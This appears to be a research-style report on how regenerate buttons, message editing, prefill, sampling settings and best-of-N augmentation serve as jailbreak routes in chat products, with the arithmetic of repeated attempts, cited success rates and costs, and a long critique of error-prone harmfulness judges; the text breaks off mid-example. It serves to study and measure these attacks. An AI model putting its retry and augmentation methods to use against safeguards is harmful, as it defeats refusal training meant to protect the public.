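# Regenerate buttons, message editing and resampling as attack surfaces in chat products

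## How chat products let a user try again

Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini send a user's message to a large language model and show the reply. Most also let the user ask for another version of a reply or edit an earlier message. Developers who build software on the same models have at times also been able to write the first words of the model's reply or set how much randomness went into it. Users and developers mostly use these features for ordinary reasons, such as replacing a reply that was too long, fixing a typo in a question, or making the output start in a particular format.

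The features matter for security because companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers, and the models do not refuse perfectly consistently. A user who is refused can try again with almost no effort. Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. This report covers the part of a chat product's attack surface made up of the controls that let a user regenerate a reply, change the text the model works from, or change how the software picks each word. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the simplest one using these controls is to repeat the request.

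### Why the same question can get two different answers

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far (the developer's instructions, the conversation, whatever part of the reply already exists) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The standard conversion is

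$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. A low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows it.

A model can give many possible replies to the same request, some much more likely than others. Each attempt (one request sent and the one response it returns) samples one of them. Early tokens strongly affect the reply because every later token builds on them. Once the first few words amount to a refusal, the most likely continuation is the rest of the refusal. But if the model happens to sample a token that begins an answer, it continues from text that has already started to answer.

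Refusal training lowers the probability that a model will answer a harmful request, but it need not reduce that probability to zero. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, some of which contains harmful information. The developer then trains it further, partly on harmful requests, and rewards refusals, which raises the scores of refusing tokens in that kind of context. The formula above still gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that ordinary safety training may amount to "probabilistic suppression" of harmful replies rather than ruling them out. They offer this as a hypothesis about behaviour and note that it is not direct evidence about what knowledge remains in the model's parameters.

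Suppose the first token of a reply has only two options, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, and the refusing token scores 4.6 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the answering token about 1% of the time. That falls to roughly 0.3% at 0.8 and rises to about 4.5% at 1.5, while close to zero the model effectively always refuses. Real replies are more complicated because they can begin in many ways, and one that opens helpfully can still turn into a refusal. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible reply, so the choice between refusing and answering may come hundreds of tokens earlier, in text the user doesn't look at.

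### The controls, one by one

A regenerate button (also "retry" or "try again") draws another response to the same input, which is usually called resampling. Products handle the old reply differently. Cloudscape, a design system for web applications, recommends deleting every message after the regenerated response so that the conversation follows one consistent path. Ably's *Edit and regenerate*, documentation for a software kit for building chat features, describes a tree that keeps the old reply and adds the new one as another branch from the same user message.

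The two designs are equivalent for an attacker, because in both, regenerating produces a new reply to the user's message without the refusal in the model's context. If the attacker instead types the request again further down the chat, the refusal is still part of the text that the model continues, and a model that has just refused is, other things equal, likely to refuse again.

Editing and resending also lets the user change the message before the model generates a new response. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* advises users that when an automated safety check flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". This advice is for honest users who need to retry after the check flags legitimate work by mistake, but someone with worse intentions can follow it equally well and learns from every flag which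 wording to avoid.

Branching keeps several versions of a conversation available at once. OpenAI added a "Branch in a new chat" command to ChatGPT in September 2025, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* presented it as a way to follow a tangent without losing the main thread. An attacker can use branching to build up a long conversation once, then try many different endings from the same point. A ChatGPT user complained in the forum post *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* that an edit now made the earlier branch unreachable, but that hardly matters to an attacker whose earlier branch ended in a refusal.

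A user might also edit the assistant's side of the conversation. If a program sends the full history with each request, whoever controls the program can alter the model's earlier replies, for example to insert an agreement the model never wrote. Prefill is the special case in which the user or developer supplies the opening of the model's next reply. The model then continues from that opening, much as in the lucky draw described above, but the opening doesn't depend on chance. Developers have used prefill to force a format, for example by starting the reply with the first character of a data file.

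Temperature is one of several sampling settings. Top-k restricts each draw to the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same input can give the same reply twice. In the toy case above, a top-p of 0.9 would remove the answering token, because the refusing token alone holds 99% of the probability. A setting like that gives much weaker protection when probability is spread over many possible openings and there are thousands of later tokens to draw.

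### Which products have which controls

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* told users that they could edit any of their messages, retry any response, and branch from an earlier point into a new chat. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only* reported that OpenAI's help page for the preceding models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, limited editing to the latest message and retrying to the latest response. Complaints in a forum thread from that period, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, are consistent with the report. Neither is a strong source, and neither gives a reason for the restriction. OpenAI's newer help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, no longer has a section on editing and retrying, so the GPT-5.5 page is the latest of these to describe those features. The GPT-6 page does describe a slider for how long the model thinks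 before replying, but the slider doesn't control temperature, which sets the randomness of each draw.

Claude's app lets a user click "Edit" on any previous message to start a new branch, which Anthropic recommends in its help pages as a way to experiment. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive chats, it still let users edit and retry earlier messages in those chats so that they wouldn't lose long, important conversations.

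Google is more restrictive about regenerating. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, users can regenerate only the most recent response in a chat, and can switch between its versions with the arrows below it. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says that users can also edit a prompt to get a new response, and that Gemini shows alternative drafts of its latest reply for some prompts.

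Developers reach models through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An API has no regenerate button, but a program can send the same request a thousand times in a loop. Developers can also try out a model by hand in a playground, a web page that displays the API's settings. Open-weight models have downloadable parameters, so users can run them on their own machines with software of their choice, such as the popular program Ollama. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their three test models through Ollama and set the temperature, top-k, top-p and seed directly. They note that Ollama's documented default temperature is 0.8. A local user who changes no settings therefore still samples with some randomness.

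In the table, a dash means that the help pages named above describe no such control.

| Control | ChatGPT | Claude app | Gemini app | Claude API | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | Any response (GPT-5.5 help page) | Yes, including earlier turns | Latest response only | Send the request again | Yes |
| Edit and resend | Any user message (GPT-5.5 help page) | Any previous message | Yes | Yes, but Opus 5.5 can reject a changed history | Yes |
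| Branch | Into a new chat | By editing an earlier message | – | Resend part of the history with a new ending | Yes |
| Edit the assistant's text | – | – | – | Same limit as for editing messages | Yes |
| Prefill | – | – | – | Withdrawn from recent models | Yes |
| Temperature | – | – | – | Withdrawn from recent models | Yes |

The limit on editing in the Claude API is recent. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the API checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model produced that block, and it can return an error if the history was altered.

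Regenerating and editing are the two controls in the table that nearly everyone has. Prefill and temperature, in the bottom rows, are developer features that ordinary users of consumer apps can't set. Much jailbreak research still uses them, because researchers usually work through APIs or on open-weight models. If an experiment raised the temperature or wrote the opening of the reply, its success rate describes what a developer could do with that model. The result applies to the public app only if the app has the same control.

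### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a given request has a probability *p* of getting a harmful response on any one attempt. The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *N* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

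Nguyen and colleagues give the example of *p* = 0.01, where each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the 90th power, or about 0.40, so at least one succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the model is no weaker on the ninetieth attempt than on the first. A user passes even odds at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at about the 300th. When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *N*, so if *p* is ten times smaller, a user needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. At *p* = 0.001, reaching 60% takes about 900 attempts.

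The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, and that *p* is fixed. Regenerating comes close to independence because every draw starts from the same input. Attempts are not independent when the user asks again beneath a refusal, or when an attacker studies each failure and rewords the request. A fixed *p* is a reasonable assumption for one unchanged request to one unchanged model at the same settings, but not when the user edits the message or a benchmark averages over requests of unequal difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present the calculation as an illustration and warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks.

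Researchers summarise such experiments with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. ASR@*N* is the share of requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. With *n* requests, where $y_{it}$ is the response to request $q_i$ on attempt *t*, and *J* equals 1 when the judge finds that response harmful,

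$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le N\,\right]$$

ASR@*N*, the attack success rate over *N* tries, measures the share of requests that get at least one harmful response, not the share of responses that are harmful. If 50 requests get 100 responses each, and exactly one response to each request is harmful, then only 1% of the responses are harmful but ASR@100 is 100%. A reader who sees "100%" without the *N* will badly overestimate how often a single try produces a harmful response.

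Nguyen and colleagues raise the problem that repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent from one response to the next, it will flag at least one of 90 harmless responses to the same request about 60% of the time, by the same formula as before. The experiment will then record a success that never happened. An error rate that hardly matters in a single-attempt test can dominate the results of a test with hundreds of attempts, so the reliability of a high ASR@*N* depends on the judge's accuracy.

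### Where a defence can sit

A company that wants to stop this kind of search can act in three places. An interface-level mitigation limits what users or developers can do with the product, by removing a setting, capping retries, or rejecting an altered history. A filter is a check outside the model's own answer that can block a request or a response. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and may send a flagged request to a less capable model (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*). A model-level mitigation changes the model itself, usually by training, so that harmful responses become less likely. Companies combine these measures; OpenAI, for instance, describes GPT-5.6 as having protections trained into the model along with real-time checks and monitoring.

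A cap on retries lowers *N* in the formula, while training lowers *p*. A filter on responses multiplies *p* by the share of harmful responses that it misses. With *p* = 0.01 and 90 attempts, the chance of a success is about 60%. A hard cap of five attempts would reduce it to about 5%. Training that made harmful responses ten times rarer would reduce it to about 9% with all 90 attempts still allowed, and so would a filter that caught nine in ten harmful responses, if its misses were independent of one another. Removing prefill or temperature controls leaves *N* unchanged but takes away a means of raising *p*.

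These figures overstate how well the cap works, because they assume the user can't get past the limit of five, for example by opening another chat or account. They also apply only where a company runs the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retry without limit, write the opening of every reply and leave out any filter. The only one of these defences that comes with the download is any safety training the model has had, which the user can weaken with further training.

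## Asking the same question a hundred times

In a 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues came close to testing a regenerate button. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and sent each one 100 times to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They didn't translate, reword or disguise the requests, and they left the temperature at Ollama's default of 0.8.

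With one response per request, the attack success rate was 0% under all three automated judges. With 100 responses per request, the rate depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | What counts as a success | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The response contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A model trained on human preferences between answers gives a risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
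| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | The response is specific and convincing enough, and isn't a refusal | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | The author's own judgement | – | about 42% |

Keyword matching does not distinguish between nonsense, an off-topic answer and a usable set of instructions. The 100% figure therefore means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request.

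The Qwen3 judge had a stricter test. StrongREJECT is a published set of scoring instructions that combines three ratings:

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A response succeeds if *z* is above 0.5, so ratings of 3 and 4 pass but 3 and 3 fall just short. The rubric also counts a response with no specific help as a refusal, which should exclude most gibberish. The author who read the responses by hand, without written criteria, mostly agreed when this judge marked one as a success.

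A single-response result of 0% and a hundred-response result of 50% are compatible. If every request had a 0.7% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, about half of the requests would produce one within 100 attempts. A single pass over all 50 requests would still find no harmful responses about 70% of the time, so a clean pass proves little. Real requests differ in difficulty, so 0.7% is only an illustration.

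It is unclear how many of the 100 responses the Qwen3 judge scored. In the main part of the study, it scored every candidate and kept the best. For the repeated requests, Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the best candidate with the fine-tuned classifier's scorer. If the Qwen3 judge then scored only that response, it had one chance per request to raise a false alarm instead of 100, but it could also have missed harmful responses that the scorer did not choose.

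The experiment is also small, covering one old model and 50 requests. The researchers didn't repeat the whole run to see how much the results vary, or check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. They say their findings can't establish how deployed systems behave. A current chat product has a newer model and often filters around it, so the 50% isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

### More models and up to a thousand attempts

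In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled one to five responses per request from DistilGPT2, two small Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma model. Sampling more responses revealed more harmful output. Most of the increase came by about the third response, and Luo and Gowda recommend three as a practical number for safety audits.

That advice doesn't hold for a persistent user. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will nearly always fail five times in a row, so the design could hardly detect rare successes. With three responses per request, Luo and Gowda also had only 16 successful outputs from DistilGPT2 and four from Gemma. They used simple rules to decide which outputs were harmful and didn't correct for the rules' mistakes.

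In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 unaltered requests from HarmBench, another standard benchmark, to four open-weight models and drew 1,000 responses to each request. A model fine-tuned to apply the StrongREJECT criteria judged the responses. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success at a temperature of 0.7.

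| Model | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The last two models had extra defensive training. Circuit breakers train a model to produce meaningless text when it would otherwise produce something harmful. The "deeply aligned" model learned to go back to refusing even after it had begun to comply. Both defences held up far better than ordinary safety training, but each model still failed on about one request in eleven when each request was tried 1,000 times.

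For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate kept rising well past the third attempt, but more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success. If that chance were 12% per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 72% of requests, but the measured figure was 31%. Some requests must succeed nearly every time while others succeed very rarely or never. Using the benchmark average as each request's chance will therefore overstate what a few retries achieve.

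The deeply aligned Llama 2 reached 4% after 100 attempts, compared with 50% for the ordinary Llama 2 in a separate experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The two research groups used different requests, settings and judges, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra training.

Beyer and colleagues were mainly interested in combining resampling with attacks that search for a better wording. One such attack, GCG, appends a string of tokens to the request and adjusts that string using calculations on the model's parameters. Researchers usually draw a single response after the search. When Beyer and colleagues drew 50, GCG's success rate rose from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 3 1B. Gemma looked safer than Llama with one response but less safe with 50.

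Extra responses also took little computation. One step of the GCG search used about as much computation as 92 responses, and an attack typically takes hundreds of steps. An attacker without access to the model's parameters can't run GCG, but can still request more responses to the same question.

### How repetition multiplies a judge's mistakes

In all of these experiments, a single false alarm is enough to count a request as broken, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated attempts in the same way as the chance of a real failure.

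Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. Now give it 100 responses to one request from a model that refuses every time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{100}\approx 0.39$$

The experiment would report a successful jailbreak for about 39% of requests even though the model never failed. After 1,000 attempts, the figure would be 99%. To keep false successes to 5% of requests over 100 attempts each, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 2,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge is this accurate would require testing it on nearly 6,000 harmless responses labelled by people, without a single mistake.

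Missing some harmful responses matters less when the same request is sampled many times. A judge that catches only 17% of harmful responses will still catch at least one out of ten about 85% of the time, if its misses are independent. So a judge that scores poorly on single responses may still be reasonably good at finding requests that break the model, and one with an excellent score may wrongly flag many requests as broken.

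The independence assumption matters because if a judge misreads a request the same way every time, repetition adds no new false successes, since that request already counted as broken after the first response. Real judges seem to make both consistent and random errors. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) compared the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to pairs of responses with identical text. The labels differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. These differences can only come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature and so was somewhat random.

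Researchers can correct for known error rates, but they need to do it before they combine the attempts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\theta=\frac{m+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here *m* is the share of responses that the judge flags, $q_1$ is the share of harmful responses it catches, $q_0$ is the share of harmless responses it correctly clears, and *θ* is the estimated true share of harmful responses. If a judge flags 1.5% of responses, catches 90% of harmful ones and clears 99.5% of harmless ones, the estimate is 1.1%. If the same judge flags only 0.5%, the estimate is zero, since false alarms alone would explain every flag. A tiny error in $q_0$ therefore changes the estimate a lot when harmful responses are rare, which is when researchers need many attempts to find them.

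### What happens when people check the judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority verdict. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The last column follows from the other figures, which imply about 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses.

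| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | about 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | about 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | about 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | about 0.6% |

The HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained to detect harmful responses, catches nearly all of them but raises many false alarms. The other three judges are general chat models that Gao prompted without tuning the prompt, and the two Qwen models miss most harmful responses. A judge with a 16% error rate would mark at least one of ten harmless responses as a successful attack more than 80% of the time. The error rate could be much lower in a resampling experiment, because ordinary refusals are easier to recognise than the responses in this set, many of which came from jailbreak attacks. The lowest rate in the table is also based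 on only about two mistakes.

Gao also found that adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. These judges could therefore miss harmful answers when a model refuses first and then answers anyway, which would make the measured success rate too low. The HarmBench classifier almost never made this mistake.

Gao suggests correcting a published success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge that catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones has a precision of 67% if 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and 17% if 0.1% are. About 45% of the responses in Gao's set were harmful, so precision measured on it would be far too high for a model that refuses 99 times in 100.

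Beyer and colleagues measured the StrongREJECT judge's precision on their own data. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had flagged. Precision was 59% for attacks that drew a single response and 54% for requests where the judge had flagged only one of many responses, the cases most likely to be false alarms.

Beyer and colleagues then estimated the chance that at least one flagged response to each request was genuine. At 54% precision, that chance is 54% with one flagged response and about 90% with three, again assuming independent errors. Most broken requests had several flagged responses, so the correction lowered GCG's success rate with 50 responses only slightly, from 65% to 62% on Llama 3.1 8B. The single-response rate fell from 32% to 25%. The stated precision implies a larger drop, to 19% (59% of 32%), and the other single-response figures show the same mismatch. Beyer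 and colleagues corrected only the results for the search-based attacks, so the figures for plain resampling in the earlier table still include false alarms.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much harsher result with a larger set of human labels. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, including plain resampling and best-of-N jailbreaking. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, and Hughes and colleagues, who introduced it, used unaltered requests as a baseline. People then rated 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

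In the case Schwinn and colleagues highlight, best-of-N had the highest raw success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N tried each request up to 10,000 times, so the judge had far more chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success than it did with the other attacks.

The size of that fall depends on the correction method. Multiplying by precision is right if each broken request has exactly one flagged response. If a request has ten flagged responses, each with an independent 22% chance of being genuine, there is about a 92% chance that at least one is genuine. Schwinn and colleagues show this effect and advise researchers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Their result is good evidence against trusting best-of-N scores based on first hits, but it doesn't show that best-of-N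 is a weak attack, because an attacker who reads the responses will notice a useless one and keep sampling.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues tested four further judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses and found accuracy close to chance. On plain resampling of Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time, compared with 90% in Gao's test. But one judge had already labelled all the responses in Schwinn's test harmful, correctly or not, so they were unusually hard cases. The study doesn't show that judges guess at random when a model plainly refuses.

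Stronger judges still disagree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0%. The researchers counted an attempt as a jailbreak only when at least four of the five judges rated it harmful. That rule removes many false alarms, but Schwinn and colleagues found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

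### Suppressed answers or incoherent text

Nguyen and colleagues leave open two explanations for their result. The one they propose is that suppression is probabilistic, so 100 draws are enough to find some of the suppressed answers. The other is that the extra draws mostly produced garbled text that judges mistook for harmful answers. Both can happen in the same experiment, so it matters how much of the increase each one explains.

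Garbled text clearly explains part of the apparent success rate. Keyword matching counted every request as a success, but a person found a real success for only about 42% of them. The other apparent jailbreaks were nonsense, evasions or answers to a different question.

Judge error is a weaker explanation for the successes measured with stricter judges. If the StrongREJECT judge often scored nonsense as harmful, the measured success rate should have risen at temperatures high enough to make responses incoherent. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per request from Llama 3.1 8B at different temperatures and found that success peaked near 1.0 and dropped sharply above it, as the responses became incoherent.

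Their human labels support the same conclusion. The single responses in their comparison came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so it involves no randomness. If randomness were producing the false alarms, precision should have been much higher for those responses than for the sampled ones, but it was only five percentage points higher (59% against 54%). Many false alarms probably came from readable responses that neither refused nor helped. When Beyer and colleagues plotted the judge's ratings, they found a distinct cluster of these responses with middling harm scores.

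In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had the judge label gibberish separately from harm. Broadwater sent each of 90 requests 100 times to each of four models at a temperature of zero, and gives the full breakdown for two of them. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses and harmful content in 1.3%. Google's Gemma 3N produced no gibberish and harmful content in 5.4%. If the judge had looked only for missing refusals, most of the responses it counted from GPT-OSS-20B would have been gibberish, compared with none from Gemma 3N.

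High temperature doesn't explain the gibberish from GPT-OSS-20B either. The model's total failure rate, which includes gibberish, fell from about 8% at a temperature of zero to about 3% at 0.8. Since harmful and evasive responses together made up less than 2% at zero, most of the drop must have been in gibberish.

Larsen's results also suggest that models really do change their answers. Larsen drew 20 responses to each of 876 plainly worded harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the temperature and the seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Two judges labeled the responses from two of the models, and counting only responses on which both agreed reduced the share of requests with mixed verdicts from 26.8% to 17.5%. Disagreement between judges can't explain the remaining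 changes, though some could still come from mistakes that both judges made.

Some of that variation has little to do with suppressed dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, complying 46% of the time, and almost perfectly consistent on requests about self-harm. Its training may simply have been unclear about whether to refuse requests for copyrighted text. That can't explain the result of Nguyen and colleagues, because none of their 50 requests asked for copyrighted text.

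The evidence favours suppression as the main explanation for the 42% to 50% of requests that broke under the stricter checks, at least for small open-weight models. The rest remain uncertain, because a request that produces no harmful response in 100 independent attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3% per attempt. The experiment can't distinguish a request that the model always refuses from one that it answers once in 200 attempts.

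## Best-of-N jailbreaking: altering the message on every attempt

Regenerating varies only the reply, but editing the message before each attempt varies the input too. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated these edits and measured how often they jailbroke the leading models of the time.

Hughes and colleagues' program randomly alters the form of a harmful request and sends it to the model. A judge checks the response. If the response isn't harmful, the program alters the original request in a new random way and tries again, stopping at the first success or after *N* attempts. For text, the alterations, which the paper calls augmentations, were scrambled letters inside words, random capitals and the occasional wrong character. The researchers chose how often to apply each one by checking that a person could still read the result.

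The program doesn't use refusals to choose its next attempt. Other automated attacks use a second model to read each refusal and write a better prompt, or they calculate with the target's parameters, as GCG does. Best-of-N only has to send a message and read the reply, so anyone with API access can run it, and someone with a chat window could do the same slowly by hand. Because each attempt is independent, the formula for repeated attempts still applies to each request, with *p* now being the average chance of success over all the ways of altering that request.

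### Results on the models of 2024

Hughes and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests, excluding those about copyright or dependent on an accompanying passage. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each request, at a temperature of 1, and switched off the optional safety filter in Google's API because an attacker would do the same. The table gives the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded within a given number of attempts, and the cost of the full search.

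| Model | 100 attempts | 500 | 10,000 | Cost of the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 81% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 80% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 66% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 35% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 23% | 50% | $3,428 |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 requests once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to one of them (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none.

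Some requests succeeded within a few attempts and others took thousands, with no clear divide between easy and hard ones. The same requests tended to be hard to jailbreak on every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models were almost as similar as rankings from two runs of the same model.

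Hughes and colleagues put the cost of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o, which broke half of the requests, at about $9 in total, including the judge. That figure is probably too low. The program stops retrying a request once an attempt succeeds, so the early rounds, when most requests are still being tried, should cost the most. But the costs in the paper rise almost in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests that the researchers spread the cost of the full search evenly over all the rounds. The first 100 attempts per request may have cost several times as much, which would still be cheap.

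### How far to trust the success rates

Hughes and colleagues guarded against the kind of judge errors that inflated Schwinn and colleagues' raw best-of-N scores. They used GPT-4o as the judge and added rules to discard common false alarms, such as very short responses, restatements of the request, and attempts to decode the odd spelling. They then reviewed every remaining flagged response by hand.

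That review probably made some of the rates too low. The program stopped at the first flagged response, so if a person later rejected that response, the request counted as unbroken even though further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off after many attempts.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" used a generous standard for success, counting any response that gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. The paper reports that most successful responses were comprehensive, but it doesn't break the totals down by severity, so the 78% for Sonnet isn't the share of requests that got a complete and usable answer.

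### Images and speech

The same search also worked on images and audio. Hughes and colleagues drew each request as text in an image, then varied the font, size, colour, position and background. With up to 7,200 attempts, this jailbroke GPT-4o on 56% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33%, compared with 87% and 77% for typed text with as many attempts.

For audio, people read the requests aloud and the program varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise. The attack succeeded on 71% of requests to the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT's voice mode. On Gemini 1.5 Pro it succeeded on 59%, compared with 48% for typed text, so a model can be more vulnerable to one kind of input than another.

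### What editing adds to regenerating

As a baseline, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times without altering it, as a very persistent user of a regenerate button would. Altering the request on each attempt worked far better.

| Model | 500 altered attempts | 500 plain attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | about 2.5% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | about 19% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | about 7% | 3.5 |

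The column for plain attempts is the altered rate divided by the ratio, but it is unclear which ratio belongs to which model. In the body of the paper, Hughes and colleagues give GPT-4o a rate of 56% and a 22-fold improvement, and Sonnet 68% and a 3.5-fold improvement. Their cost table roughly reverses the rates, with 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet. Most likely the two names were swapped in the text, and the 22-fold improvement belongs to Sonnet. Sonnet's plain rate would then be 2.5%, or four requests out of 159, which is plausible for a model that failed on one of them at the first try.

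A figure caption in the same paper gives Sonnet's baseline as 0%, which would make a ratio impossible to calculate. The caption probably refers to the image test, where plain requests never succeeded on Sonnet.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, repeated the text attack on small open-weight models with no added defences, using 100 HarmBench requests and 100 attempts at each. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B. Single attempts succeeded 11%, 17% and 4% of the time, respectively.

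The Llama result can be roughly compared with Beyer and colleagues' plain resampling of the same model, although the two groups used different judges and temperatures. Single plain attempts succeeded 12% of the time, about as often as the altered ones, but 100 plain attempts per request succeeded at least once on only 44% of requests. If the comparison holds, altering the text doesn't raise the average success rate but spreads the successes over more requests. A model tends to respond the same way to the same wording, so regenerating concentrates successes on requests it was already likely to answer. Altering the wording makes success more likely on requests the model usually refuses, but perhaps causes some failures on the easy ones, where the garbled text is harder to understand.

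Hughes and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suggest that the alterations increase the entropy of the model's output, meaning the spread of replies it might give. An invented example shows why that would help. Suppose a plain request succeeds once in a million attempts. Suppose also that one in 200 of its altered versions succeeds 40% of the time, while the others never do. Each altered attempt then has an average chance of

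$$\bar p=\frac{1}{200}\times 0.4=0.002$$

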